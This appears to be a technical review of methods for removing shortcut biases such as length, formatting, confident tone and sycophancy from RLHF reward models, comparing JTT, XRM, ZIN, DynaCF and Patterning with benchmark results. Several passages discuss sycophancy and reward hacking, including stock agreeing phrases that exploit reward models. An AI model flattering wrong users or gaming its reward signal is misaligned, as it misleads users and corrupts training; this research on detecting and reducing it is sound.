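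The result was different for staircase functions, which a network learns in stages, from simple terms to complex ones. Qiu and colleagues consider these functions closer to real data. The networks learned the shortcut and the core feature at the same time. Qiu and colleagues measured how well each method found the opposed examples by dividing the number of examples in both the inferred and the true set by the number in either. This score stayed below 0.5, and upweighting the inferred examples did not improve worst-group accuracy. The same happened with composite images that had a harder shortcut. They conclude that the usual benchmarks are biased toward shortcuts much simpler than the core feature, which makes these methods look more general than they are.

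They also calculate how much a learned shortcut slows learning of the core feature. The gradient toward the core feature is multiplied by 4α(1 − α), which is 0.36 at 90% agreement (α = 0.9) and 0.96 at 60%. By this formula, a length shortcut of typical strength should hardly delay a reward model in learning quality. In their experiments at about 60% agreement, the shortcut's weight in the network even declined as the network learned the core feature. Reward models may keep their preference for length because they never learn quality well enough for that preference to weaken. The low accuracy of the WebGPT reward model that Singhal and colleagues trained fits this explanation.

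Networks trained from scratch on artificial data are a limited guide to large language models. *Position* (2026), a paper on training dynamics, cites evidence that networks learn simple statistics first, such as the average of each class, and that language models learn early in training which word tends to follow which. It cautions that the real bias may be toward frequent patterns, which also tend to be simple. In reward model training data, the two responses differ in length in almost every pair, but sycophancy can affect a pair only if the prompt reveals what the user believes. If networks learn frequent patterns first, they could learn even a very simple form of sycophancy late.

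### The order in which reward models learn

No published study appears to have recorded when each feature begins to affect a reward model's score during the first pass over the preference data. The training records of Singhal and colleagues come closest, but they omit the first epoch to reduce noise, and that is when a shortcut should appear if premise 1 is right. The remaining evidence is indirect and concerns either how simply a trained reward model represents a feature or what the language model had learned before reward training.

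A reward model typically computes its score by applying a linear layer to the network's last internal state. Fein and colleagues found a direction in that state that separates long answers from short ones. Removing it from an older reward model built on the language model DeBERTa reduced the rank correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07. If a pretrained network already represents length along a single direction, the linear layer can use it from the first steps of training. The same is probably true of formatting, since headings and lists are obvious in the text.

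A reward model can probably learn early to prefer a confident tone, since Fein and colleagues were able to reduce the penalty on phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure" by removing one direction. Recognizing false confidence is harder because the model must also detect that the answer is wrong.

The same treatment did not work for sycophancy. When Fein and colleagues tried to stop reward models from agreeing with users who were wrong, the models also agreed less with users who were right, or got worse in other ways. The table gives the rates before any intervention, counting only questions that the reward model answers correctly when the user makes no suggestion.

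| Reward model | Agrees with a user who is wrong | Agrees with a user who is right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

The two Skywork-Qwen models share a training procedure but differ in size, so they give a rough idea of what a small identification model would learn. The smaller one agreed more often with users who were wrong and less often with users who were right. Averaged over the two cases, the models' agreement rates are similar, at 64% and 60%. The smaller model is mainly worse at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, so its mistakes would not isolate sycophancy. An error set built from them would contain many pairs in which a correct response agrees with the user, and upweighting those pairs would teach the final model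 to agree more.

A small model may also lack the shortcut. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that sycophancy in language models tends to increase with size. That finding concerns models that write text, and the two Skywork-Qwen reward models don't show the same trend, so the effect of size remains unclear.

Some forms of sycophancy are easy to learn. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a surface form that uses phrases like "I agree with your perspective" whatever the content of the answer. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which length and sycophancy exploits occupied nearly the same region of a reward model's internal representations, and a detector trained on one also recognized the other. If this overlap is common, an identification model that relies on length could also catch some sycophantic pairs. But the overlap is hard to reconcile with Fein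 and colleagues' finding that only the length bias can be removed by a simple linear correction.

Pretraining further complicates the idea of learning order. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage of three open language models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. After instruction tuning and before any preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. They also found a direction in each final model that makes its answers more or less sycophantic.

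Developers often build reward models on instruction-tuned language models, so the network may already represent agreement with the user before reward training. But it also already has much of the knowledge needed to judge answers. Reward training then mostly adjusts how much weight each existing feature gets, and it is not obvious that the model would learn to rely on agreement sooner than on correctness.

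Persuasive errors probably fit the premise worst. These are wrong answers that convince annotators because they are fluent, well organized and apparently well supported. Good answers have the same properties, so a reward model is likely to learn what makes an answer convincing while it learns what makes one good. When annotators are convinced, their label favours the wrong answer. If an early model also scores that answer higher, it matches the label, and the pair never enters the error set.

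A developer could test directly whether a reward model learns shortcuts first by saving it at short intervals during the first epoch and running each copy on RM-Bench. If it learns length and formatting first, the accuracy gap between Easy and Hard should open before accuracy on Normal rises. The questions from Fein and colleagues would allow a similar test for sycophancy. Both tests work only for shortcuts that someone has already identified, so they cannot confirm that the model also learns unknown shortcuts first.

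### What extra variables can restore

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but a method can still succeed on a particular dataset. Lin and colleagues trained models to classify land cover from satellite measurements outside Africa and tested them on Africa. EIIL reached 64.8% accuracy, compared with 58.3% for ordinary training. But when they trained models on the prices of older houses and tested them on newer ones, EIIL's mean squared error was 0.96, twice the 0.48 of ordinary training.

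Lin and colleagues' simulated data suggest when EIIL fails. Each example had an invariant feature and a shortcut of similar difficulty, and the shortcut became less reliable partway through data collection. The table gives the lowest accuracy across four test environments. ZIN is the method Lin and colleagues propose.

| Invariant feature matches the label | Shortcut matches the label, on average | Ordinary training | EIIL | ZIN | IRM with the true environments |
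|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 57.3% | 16.8% | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| 80% | 85% | 25.8% | 49.2% | 75.4% | 75.7% |
| 90% | 95% | 23.4% | 53.8% | 75.9% | 76.5% |

EIIL did much worse than ordinary training when the invariant feature predicted the labels better than the shortcut did, and much better when the shortcut was the better predictor. Carefully collected preference labels should agree with quality more often than with length, so they fall under the first case unless length is far easier to learn.

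ZIN nearly matched IRM in all three cases because it also had the collection time of each example. It learns to divide the data into environments using only extra variables like this one. It chooses the division under which a separate classifier for each environment would improve most on a shared one, and trains the model to keep that improvement small.

Lin and colleagues prove that ZIN identifies the invariant features if the extra variables meet two conditions, along with some technical assumptions:

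1. The extra variables add no information about the label once the model has the invariant features.
2. For every shortcut, some division based on the extra variables changes how well the shortcut predicts the label.

Both conditions are necessary, because ZIN discards a genuine feature if the first fails and keeps a shortcut if the second fails. The proofs cover selecting features and linear combinations of them, but not the general non-linear features that a large network learns.

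Methods that can freely assign each example to an environment based on its input and label violate the first condition, and Lin and colleagues name EIIL as one of them. Some of the resulting divisions are harmless. In the example with length as the shortcut, if the pairs are divided by whether the longer response won, the more correct response wins 75% of the pairs in both groups. But such a method can also produce a division that makes correctness look unstable, and nothing in the data prevents this.

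ZIN does not require anyone to name the shortcut. One test involved recognizing smiling in CelebA portraits, with gender as the shortcut. ZIN received no gender labels, only other attributes such as age, blond hair and glasses. With one attribute, its worst test accuracy was 47.6%, the same as for ordinary training. It rose to 63.5% with four attributes and 67.3% with seven, compared with 75.0% for IRM with environments based on gender. A method can thus detect an unknown shortcut if the shortcut's reliability varies with something recorded in the dataset.

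The conditions can also be used to assess candidate environments for preference data. Annotator identity can fail the first condition because annotators differ in their values, and the identity of the generating model can fail the second because models share habits. Prompt topic resembles the climate variables in the land-cover test, which help predict the label directly. ZIN reached 62.5% on that test with climate and 66.1% with location. For sycophancy, a promising variable would be whether the annotator shares the user's opinion, since responses that agree with the user should win less often when the annotator does not. The dataset would need to record both people's opinions.

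Chen and colleagues point out that a developer cannot confirm that a variable meets the conditions without further assumptions. They propose using no extra variables and instead assume that every shortcut varies between environments and that the same part, invariant or spurious, is stronger in all of them. They write that this resolves Lin and colleagues' counterexample. But both explanations of the length example meet these assumptions, because length is the stronger predictor in every batch under either one, and they still produce identical data. To choose between the explanations, Chen and colleagues' method divides the data using an assistant model's mistakes, which works only if that model relies on the spurious part.

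## Tuning without group labels

Even if a network learns the shortcut first, JTT works only with suitable settings for the length of the first run, the weight of the error set, the strength of the networks' regularization and the stopping point of the second run. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues tried first runs of 40, 50 and 60 epochs and three combinations of learning rate and regularization. The regularization they chose for JTT, using group-labelled validation images, was 10,000 times as strong as the regularization they chose for ordinary training.

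### Why average accuracy chooses badly

Without group labels, a method can be tuned on average validation accuracy instead of worst-group validation accuracy. But if the validation data contain the same correlation as the training data, using the shortcut raises average accuracy. Liu and colleagues tuned three methods on each metric and measured worst-group accuracy on test images.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned on average accuracy | Waterbirds, tuned on worst-group accuracy | CelebA, tuned on average accuracy | CelebA, tuned on worst-group accuracy |
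|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| LfF | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

Ordinary training reached 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA when tuned with group labels. All three methods fell below these figures when tuned on average accuracy, which typically selected weaker regularization and longer training.

Average accuracy should be less misleading on preference data, where the shortcut is less reliable. If the shortcut agrees with the label on 95% of examples, as in Waterbirds, a change that loses one point of accuracy on those examples raises average accuracy only if it gains more than 19 points on the rest. If the shortcut agrees with the label on 60% of examples, a gain of more than 1.5 points is enough.

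Even so, tuning on average accuracy favours the shortcut. Suppose that content adds q to a pair's margin, where q is normally distributed with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, and that length adds s on the 60% of pairs that are aligned and subtracts s on the opposed pairs. A model with s = 0 is right on 69.2% of both groups. Average accuracy peaks at 70.5% when s = 0.41, where the model is right on 81.7% of aligned pairs and 53.8% of opposed ones, much like the Qwen2.5-7B reward model of Zhao and colleagues. Tuning on average accuracy would therefore raise it by 1.4 points but lower accuracy on opposed pairs by 15 points. The 1.4-point gain is about the size of the sampling error on 1,000 validation pairs.

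### How few group labels are enough

Liu and colleagues also tuned JTT on smaller validation sets. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 86.7% with the full set, 84.0% with a fifth of it, 86.9% with a tenth and 76.0% with a twentieth. On CelebA, it was 81.1% with the full set, a fifth and a tenth, and 82.2% with a twentieth. These results show the drop on Waterbirds, although a caption in the paper places it on CelebA. The main text matches the results, reporting success with 119 Waterbirds images (a tenth of the set) and 993 CelebA portraits (a twentieth).

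A twentieth of the Waterbirds set is about 60 images. If waterbirds are as common there as in the training data, about seven of the 60 show a waterbird on land, and one mistake changes that group's accuracy by 14 percentage points. Delzer and Bender had the same problem on a version of CelebA with very few minority examples for validation. The setting that performed best on the validation data did not perform best on the test data.

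Assigning a hundred group labels takes little work, but whoever does it must already know the shortcut, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers still rely on group labels when they compare methods. For example, *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses worst-group accuracy to choose the final version of every model it tests, including those trained without group labels.

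### Worst-class accuracy

In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models to compare 20 methods on 12 datasets. They also tested stopping criteria that don't use group labels. The table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy each criterion lost compared with the best possible point to stop training, averaged over six datasets, including CheXpert (chest X-rays) and MetaShift (photographs of cats and dogs).

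| Criterion | Average loss | CelebA | CheXpert | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the worst class | 1.8 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Accuracy averaged over classes | 2.7 | 4.4 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Overall accuracy | 15.0 | 18.6 | 30.9 | 1.9 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that a developer with a good model selection criterion may not need group labels for validation. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* likewise uses worst-class accuracy when group labels are missing.

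Tuning on worst-class accuracy seems to work largely by preserving accuracy on rare classes. The four datasets where tuning on overall accuracy did worst all have imbalanced classes. On MetaShift, where the only problem is a spurious correlation, tuning on worst-class accuracy was just 0.4 points better than tuning on overall accuracy.

Preference pairs have no real classes, only the arbitrary order of the two responses. If that order is random, accuracy is the same, apart from chance, whether the preferred response comes first or second, so worst-class accuracy is as biased toward the shortcut as overall accuracy.

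Worst-class tuning helped JTT little, even on ordinary classification data. Without group labels, JTT averaged 60.1% worst-group accuracy over the 12 datasets, compared with 59.9% for ordinary training and 52.9% for LfF. On CelebA, JTT did worse than ordinary training, at 48.3% compared with 57.6%.

### XRM

Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, object that a method for discovering groups defeats its purpose if it needs group labels for tuning. Their method, XRM (cross-risk minimization), infers groups for the validation data as well as the training data:

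1. Split the training data at random into two halves and train one of two twin networks on each.
2. During training, have each twin predict the labels of the half it does not train on. If a prediction contradicts the label, replace the label with the prediction, with a probability that grows with the twin's confidence. For two classes and confidence p, the probability is 2p − 1, which is 0 at 50% confidence and 0.8 at 90%.
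3. Repeat this with different settings, and keep the pair of twins that ends with the most changed labels.
4. Put every example whose original label at least one twin gets wrong into one environment and the rest into the other.
5. Combine environment and class into groups, train a model with group DRO, and tune it for worst-group accuracy on the inferred validation groups.

The changed labels make the twins rely even more on whatever they already use to predict. On Waterbirds, nearly all the changed labels were in the two groups where the shortcut predicts the wrong label. Settings that changed more labels also led to higher worst-group accuracy in the final model.

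| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT, tuned without group labels | 71.2% | 48.3% | 65.1% | 51.0% |
| Group DRO with groups from XRM | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.1% | 72.2% |
| Group DRO with true groups | 86.5% | 88.3% | 73.4% | 73.8% |

XRM thus worked nearly as well as true group labels on these datasets, using about as much compute as one ordinary training run. It still depends on the shortcut being easier to learn than the real task. Pezeshki and colleagues tested four versions of the coloured digits. In the two where shape was the valid feature, XRM reached 71% and 82%, compared with 37% and 67% for ordinary training. In the two where colour, the simpler feature, was valid, it reached only 40% and 57%, compared with 75% and 85%. As in the experiment of Lin and colleagues, some of these versions have identical pooled training data.

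For preference pairs, changing a label means swapping the chosen and rejected responses. Suppose again that the longer response wins 6,000 of 10,000 pairs and that 20% of the labels are wrong. Twins that rely only on length would eventually change up to 4,000 labels, while twins that judge quality perfectly would change the 2,000 wrong ones. Selecting the twins that change the most labels would correctly favor the length-only twins, which are better at detecting the shortcut. But it would also favor twins that are merely inaccurate. Twins that learned a feature matching just 55% of the labels could change 4,500, and their mistakes would provide little information about length.

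### Validation with a frozen network

In *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023) build the biased model by first training a network on unlabelled images, for example to recognize when two altered images come from the same picture. They then freeze the network and train a single linear layer on top to predict the labels. This layer has little capacity to memorize difficult examples, so its mistakes should mostly be on examples that contradict the shortcut.

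The biased model has two uses. During training, it supplies a correction to the final model's scores:

score used in the loss for class y = the model's score for y + η × log P(y | biased prediction).

The probability comes from how often each label occurs with each biased prediction in the training data, and η sets the strength of the correction. The correction already accounts for what the biased model predicts, so the final model has to learn the rest. The correction is removed at test time.

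Tsirigotis and colleagues divide the validation data by true label and the biased model's prediction, and compute the accuracy in each cell. They choose all settings, and when to stop training, using the average or the minimum of these accuracies. The method reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA without group labels.

Freezing the network made the validation score track test accuracy more closely. On a set of corrupted photographs, the correlation between the two across settings was 0.82, compared with 0.69 when the biased network was trained end to end on the labels. A network trained that way can fit every training example, and the score then approaches ordinary average accuracy.

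On preference pairs, the cells reduce to two groups: pairs the biased model gets right and pairs it gets wrong. If that model is right on a share a of the training pairs, the correction with η = 1 adds log(a/(1 − a)) to the margin on the pairs it gets right and subtracts the same amount on the pairs it gets wrong. For a length-only model with a = 0.6, the correction is 0.41. Ordinary training would give length this same margin, so learning it would not lower the final model's training loss. The method also has no upweight factor to choose.

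A linear layer on a modern language model is unlikely to be so limited, since many reward models are a linear layer on a pretrained network. If the layer judged quality perfectly, the final model would learn nothing from quality, as with EIIL, and the mislabelled pairs would form a separate cell in the validation score.

Later methods also tune on groups they infer. Garg and colleagues, for instance, choose settings by worst-group accuracy on inferred validation groups. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) instead tunes on plain average validation accuracy. Its method, POTER, reached 89.3% on Waterbirds this way and 90.9% with group labels.

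That result depends on how Waterbirds was built. In its validation set, half the birds of each kind appear on the "wrong" background, so those images already make up half of plain average accuracy. Liu and colleagues appear to report averages that weight the groups as in the training data instead, which would explain why average accuracy worked so badly for tuning JTT. A random validation sample of preference pairs would keep the training data's correlation between preference and length, and someone would have to know that length matters to balance the sample.

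### Building opposed pairs for a known shortcut

For length and formatting, a program can sort existing pairs into aligned and opposed with very little computation. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures several such features by counting characters, line breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that mark bold text.

The validation set must include both aligned and opposed pairs. A reward model that always prefers the shorter response would score 100% on pairs in which the shorter response is correct, so tuning on those pairs alone would favour ever larger upweight factors.

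Wrong labels can cause overcorrection even when both groups are present. In the earlier example with 20% of labels flipped, one third of the opposed pairs are mislabelled, compared with 11% of the aligned pairs. A perfect judge of quality would therefore score only 67% on opposed pairs and 89% on aligned pairs. A model that always picks the shorter response when it is better, but also wrongly picks it in 18% of the other cases, would score 73% on both groups. Selecting by worst-group accuracy would therefore favour this model over the perfect judge.

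Pairs with checkable answers avoid this problem. Fein and colleagues had a language model attempt school mathematics problems 100 times each, and kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words, so the preference for brevity found in some newer reward models favors the wrong answer. Expanding the incorrect solutions too would provide pairs in which a preference for length favors the wrong answer. With 500 pairs in each group, the sampling error is about two points, which is small enough to detect a large length bias but too large to choose between similar upweight factors.

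RM-Bench supplies opposed pairs for formatting, but a developer who tunes on them needs a different test. Pairs for sycophancy take more work to make, because someone has to write answers that flatter the user and are wrong. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) uses such answers as an adversarial test.

Tuning may be a poor use of these pairs. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that retraining a network's last layer on a small set with group labels is enough to reach very high worst-group accuracy. POTER reached 89.8% on Waterbirds with about 60 labelled reference examples to guide its reweighting.

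### When another shortcut takes over

None of these recipes works for an unidentified shortcut, because nobody knows which feature to count or which response to alter. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) observes that earlier remedies for reward models generally handle a single bias that researchers must first identify.

Tuning against one shortcut can select a model that relies on another. Suppose two JTT runs produce reward models that both ignore length. The first scores responses by correctness and agrees with 70% of the validation labels. The second scores them by how confident they sound and agrees with 72%. When the validation pairs are grouped by whether the chosen response is longer or shorter, worst-group accuracy is 70% for the first model and 72% for the second, so the developer keeps the second. That model misranks every pair in which the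 incorrect response sounds more confident.

*Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* showed this problem in experiments on images with two shortcuts, picture style and colour. The methods were given group labels only for style. Methods that used these labels relied less on style but not necessarily less on colour. The less a method used the labels, the more robust it was to both shortcuts.

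In UrbanCars, a set of car images, the label correlates with both the background and a second object. In results collected by *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024), worst-group accuracy was 28.4% for ordinary training, 34.0% for LfF, 55.8% for JTT and 75.2% for group DRO. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) describes a "whack-a-mole" pattern on such data, in which reducing one shortcut strengthens the other.

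For reward models, the closest evidence is a length-penalty experiment by Lamparth and colleagues. At the strongest penalty, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens and accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only those two measures would have accepted the penalty. The side effects showed up only in stated confidence, which rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and in accuracy on open-ended questions, which fell from 56% to 41%.

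Two biases can cancel out in a length test. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. After adjustment for model and prompt, answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A reward model that favoured both length and agreement could therefore appear to have no length bias on similar answers.

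A larger validation set of the same kind would not solve the problem. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed test set can always distinguish a real fix from a shift to another bias, even if the true rewards are known. Their proof shows that, with the same reward model and test set, changing only the policy that training starts from can change the outcome.

They recommend using the corrected reward model for best-of-N sampling or a short reinforcement learning run, then measuring the resulting responses for correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy. They surveyed 30 published remedies and found none with enough of this evidence to show that the remedy really fixed the problem. These measurements can still miss a shift to a feature that nobody thought to track.

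## Reweighting tested on reward models

Premise 3 is that, given a good error set and a sensible upweight factor, the final model will rely on quality rather than on the shortcut. Only an experiment on preference pairs can test this. No published study appears to have trained a reward model with just-train-twice. One team has tried a close copy of learning from failure on reward models that take both images and text, and several others have tested different ways of reweighting preference pairs.

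### Learning from failure with the image removed

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, trained reward models that score answers to questions about images. They trained each model on one of three public datasets (VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V) and tested it on held-out pairs from all three. Accuracy averaged 91.4% on the dataset a model was trained on and 68.1% on the other two.

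The main shortcut was in the text. When Li and colleagues removed the images from both training and testing, accuracy on the model's own dataset fell by only 1.2 points. This can happen with datasets like POVID, where the rejected answers are good answers with false details inserted. Many of these details have nothing to do with the question, so a model can often spot the rejected answer without the image.

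The remedy trains two reward models side by side from the same starting weights. One receives the image and the text, and the other receives only the text. The weight of each pair in the main model's loss is

W = (loss of the text-only model) / (loss of the text-only model + loss of the main model).

This is the relative difficulty from LfF, applied to the Bradley-Terry loss. LfF keeps its biased model biased by using generalized cross-entropy to amplify an early lean toward the shortcut. Here, the biased model does not receive the image, so it cannot learn to check an answer against it, however long it trains. Premise 1 therefore no longer depends on the order of learning.

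Reweighting raised average accuracy on the unfamiliar datasets from 68.1% to 78.5% and lowered accuracy on the familiar one from 91.4% to 90.2%. With smaller base models of 2 and 4 billion parameters, the gains on unfamiliar data were 6.4 and 6.8 points. Li and colleagues also split the unfamiliar test pairs by whether the text-only model ranked them correctly. The ordinary reward model was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs that the text-only model got wrong, and reweighting narrowed this gap in all six combinations of training and test data.

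This is the best evidence for premise 3 on preference pairs. It also supports the idea that a method can suppress shortcuts nobody has listed, because the text-only model covers textual shortcuts in general. Balancing the test pairs for length lowered the text-only models' accuracy only slightly, so length labels would have missed most of the problem.

But Li and colleagues knew where the shortcuts were and could remove the relevant evidence by deleting one input. In ordinary text pairs, that evidence isn't confined to one input. A developer could hide the prompt from the first model, which could still learn length, formatting and a confident tone. But it would miss sycophancy, which depends on the prompt, and it would learn some real quality, since many errors are visible in the response alone. Label noise is probably also a smaller problem in POVID, because the rejected answer is a deliberately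 damaged copy of a good one.

For text, *Selective Tie Learning* proposes another two-stage method, which adds ties to the training data. A tie is a pair of equally good responses that differ in a spurious feature. The method first trains a model on the original preferences, then keeps the ties to which that model gives the largest margins in either direction. Because the responses are equally good, a large margin must come from something other than quality. A large negative margin in JTT's error set is harder to interpret, since a wrong label can also cause it. The paper proves that, under a Gaussian model of the ties, choosing them by margin is to a first approximation the best rule of its kind for reducing reliance on spurious features. The method requires someone to supply responses that are equally good.

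### Robustness to every shift within a radius

Distributionally robust training requires neither groups nor a biased first model. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, train a reward model to have a low loss on every distribution within a distance ρ of the training data:

minimize, over reward models, the maximum over distributions D within distance ρ of (average loss on D).

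The main distance is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. A radius of 0.2 therefore allows 20% of the weight to move from some pairs to others. The algorithm finds the worst such shift within each minibatch and takes a training step with the resulting weights.

For total variation, the worst shift takes weight ρ from the pairs with the lowest loss and puts all of it on the pair with the highest loss. In a batch of 100 pairs, a radius of ρ = 0.2 removes the 20 easiest pairs and gives the hardest pair 21 times its usual weight. At a radius of 1, the hardest pair gets all the weight.

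Mandal and colleagues trained reward models from Gemma-2b-it, which has 2 billion parameters, on 400,000 pairs. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, averaged over five runs.

| Radius ρ | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.5% | 45.0% | 81.0% | 66.8% | 72.3% |
| 0.1 | 96.6% | 44.3% | 80.8% | 68.9% | 72.7% |
| 0.2 | 97.1% | 42.5% | 80.9% | 71.4% | 72.9% |
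| 0.4 | 87.2% | 33.5% | 71.2% | 52.1% | 61.0% |
| 1.0 | 60.6% | 32.3% | 48.2% | 44.7% | 46.4% |

The best average is 0.6 points above ordinary training, with standard errors of 0.4 and 0.5, so the overall gain may be due to chance. Reasoning improved more clearly, but in a single run, most of that improvement came from one of seven subsets, where accuracy rose from 47.7% to 61.7%. Accuracy fell at every radius on Chat-Hard, which contains trick questions and closely matched responses. Surface features would probably mislead most in this category, so these results give little sign that the method reduced reliance on shortcuts.

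Label noise probably explains much of the decline at larger radii. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a batch of 100 pairs contains about five mislabelled ones. Once the model is reasonably accurate, the pair with the highest loss is likely to be one of those five, and a larger radius gives it even more weight.

A single radius cannot separate a change in the mix of groups from a change in the labels. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) separates them for direct preference optimization by using one radius for the mix of groups, another for the prompts within each group and a third for the preference labels. Wrong labels then cannot use up the allowance for shifts between groups. But the method needs a group index for every training pair, which label-free methods are meant to avoid, and when the radii within groups are zero, its objective reduces to a form of group DRO.

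### DynaCF and the timing of the weights

DynaCF reweights pairs according to how much the reward model's margin depends on surface features. Liu and colleagues compute the weights in four steps:

1. Before training, a program writes altered versions of each chosen response. Fixed rules neutralize formatting, verbosity, tone or stock phrases and keep the content, and automatic checks discard versions that stray too far from the original.
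2. During training, the current reward model scores each version against the unchanged rejected response, which gives a new margin m′.
3. The pair's sensitivity is the average of |m − m′| over the versions, plus a penalty for the share of versions with a negative m′.
4. The pair's weight is 1 minus its sensitivity, but never less than 0.1.

Suppose a pair has a margin of 1.2, and two altered versions of its chosen response have margins of 0.9 and 0.5. The average shift is 0.5 and neither margin is negative, so the pair's weight is 0.5. A pair with no valid altered version keeps a weight of 1.

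DynaCF and JTT both move weight away from pairs that the shortcut explains. JTT does this by multiplying the loss of every pair the first model gets wrong, including mislabelled pairs. DynaCF never gives a pair a weight above 1, so a mislabelled pair gains influence only to the extent that other pairs lose it.

Liu and colleagues trained reward models on the HelpSteer3 dataset. With Qwen3-4B, accuracy on the Hard split of RM-Bench rose from 41.3% to 50.0%, while accuracy on the Easy split barely changed, from 91.3% to 91.1%. With Qwen3-8B, Hard accuracy rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. On RewardBench 2, the smaller model improved from 63.5% to 66.1%, while the larger model's score was almost unchanged, from 67.9% to 68.0%.

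They then varied how often the program recomputes the sensitivities for Qwen3-4B.

| When DynaCF computes the weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (ordinary training) | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% | 69.0% |
| Once, before training | 88.7% | 72.1% | 38.5% | 66.4% |
| Once, after a short warmup | 90.0% | 73.2% | 40.2% | 67.7% |
| At intervals of 0.20 after the warmup | 90.6% | 75.2% | 44.1% | 70.6% |
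| At intervals of 0.05 after the warmup | 91.0% | 77.2% | 48.4% | 72.6% |
| Throughout training | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% | 73.1% |

Computing the weights only once gave worse results than using no weights, and each increase in how often the weights were updated improved results. The opposite was true of JTT on Waterbirds, where a fixed error set worked well and updating it frequently lost most of the gain.

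Part of the difference is when the weights are fixed. JTT fixes its error set after the identification model has trained for 40 to 60 epochs on Waterbirds, long enough to learn the background. DynaCF's fixed weights come from a reward model that has trained briefly or not at all. Liu and colleagues explain that such a model has not yet formed the preferences that make a pair risky, so its scores can mark reliable pairs as shortcut-sensitive. The comparison does not include weights taken once from a fully trained reward model, which would be the closest match to JTT.

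The two methods also recompute different quantities. JTT's error set contains the pairs the model gets wrong. As the final model learns the upweighted pairs, they leave the set, and a growing share of the remaining pairs are mislabelled or hard. The model may then return to the shortcut, which brings the old pairs back. DynaCF measures how far a surface edit moves the margin. When the model stops relying on formatting, that shift shrinks and the pair regains its normal weight. Frequent updates can therefore help when the score measures reliance on the shortcut, but can do harm when it measures errors.

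### Patterning

Patterning, the method of Wang and colleagues, starts from the behaviour that the developer wants to change and works back to the training pairs. They applied it to a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B, with 74,508 pairs from the Skywork preference data. The method has five steps:

1. Train a reward model in the ordinary way.
2. Generate many slightly altered copies of the trained network, using a sampling procedure that favours copies with a low training loss.
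3. For each training pair, measure how its loss varies across the copies together with the loss on the Easy, Normal and Hard splits of RM-Bench. If copies that do well on the pair also tend to do well on Hard, extra weight on the pair should lower the loss on Hard.
4. Choose a target, such as a higher loss on Easy and a lower loss on Hard, and solve for the smallest change in the weights that should produce it.
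5. Train a new reward model with those weights.

Wang and colleagues call the measurement in step 3 a susceptibility. For a pair z and a split with loss φ, it is

χ = −Cov(φ, loss on z − average training loss),

where the covariance runs over the altered copies. A negative χ means that more weight on z should reduce the loss on that split. If the susceptibilities form a matrix χ̂ with one row per split and one column per pair, the weights are

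weight of pair j = 1 + α × (χ̂⁺ × target)ⱼ,

where χ̂⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the matrix and α sets the strength of the change. Some weights come out negative. For those pairs, the program swaps the chosen and rejected responses and uses the size of the weight.

The calculation is exact only for very small changes in the weights, but Wang and colleagues made large ones. The target for three splits reversed the labels of 5.3% of the pairs, and a finer target, which set goals for each split in five separate domains, reversed 18.1%. They acknowledge that they know only from experiments that the computed direction still works for changes this large.

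With the simpler target, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard and fell by 14.0 on Easy. The overall RM-Bench score fell by 0.4 points and the RewardBench 2 score by 1.4. With the finer target, accuracy rose by 10.2 points on Hard and fell by 5.6 on Easy, but the RewardBench 2 score fell by 4.3 points.

The results behind the averages differ widely between domains. In chat, the simpler target removed the style gap, changing accuracy from 90.5% on Easy and 29.9% on Hard to 65.5% and 65.9%. In code, it changed nothing, and accuracy on Hard stayed at 29%. On safety prompts that a model should answer rather than refuse, it severely reduced accuracy on Easy.

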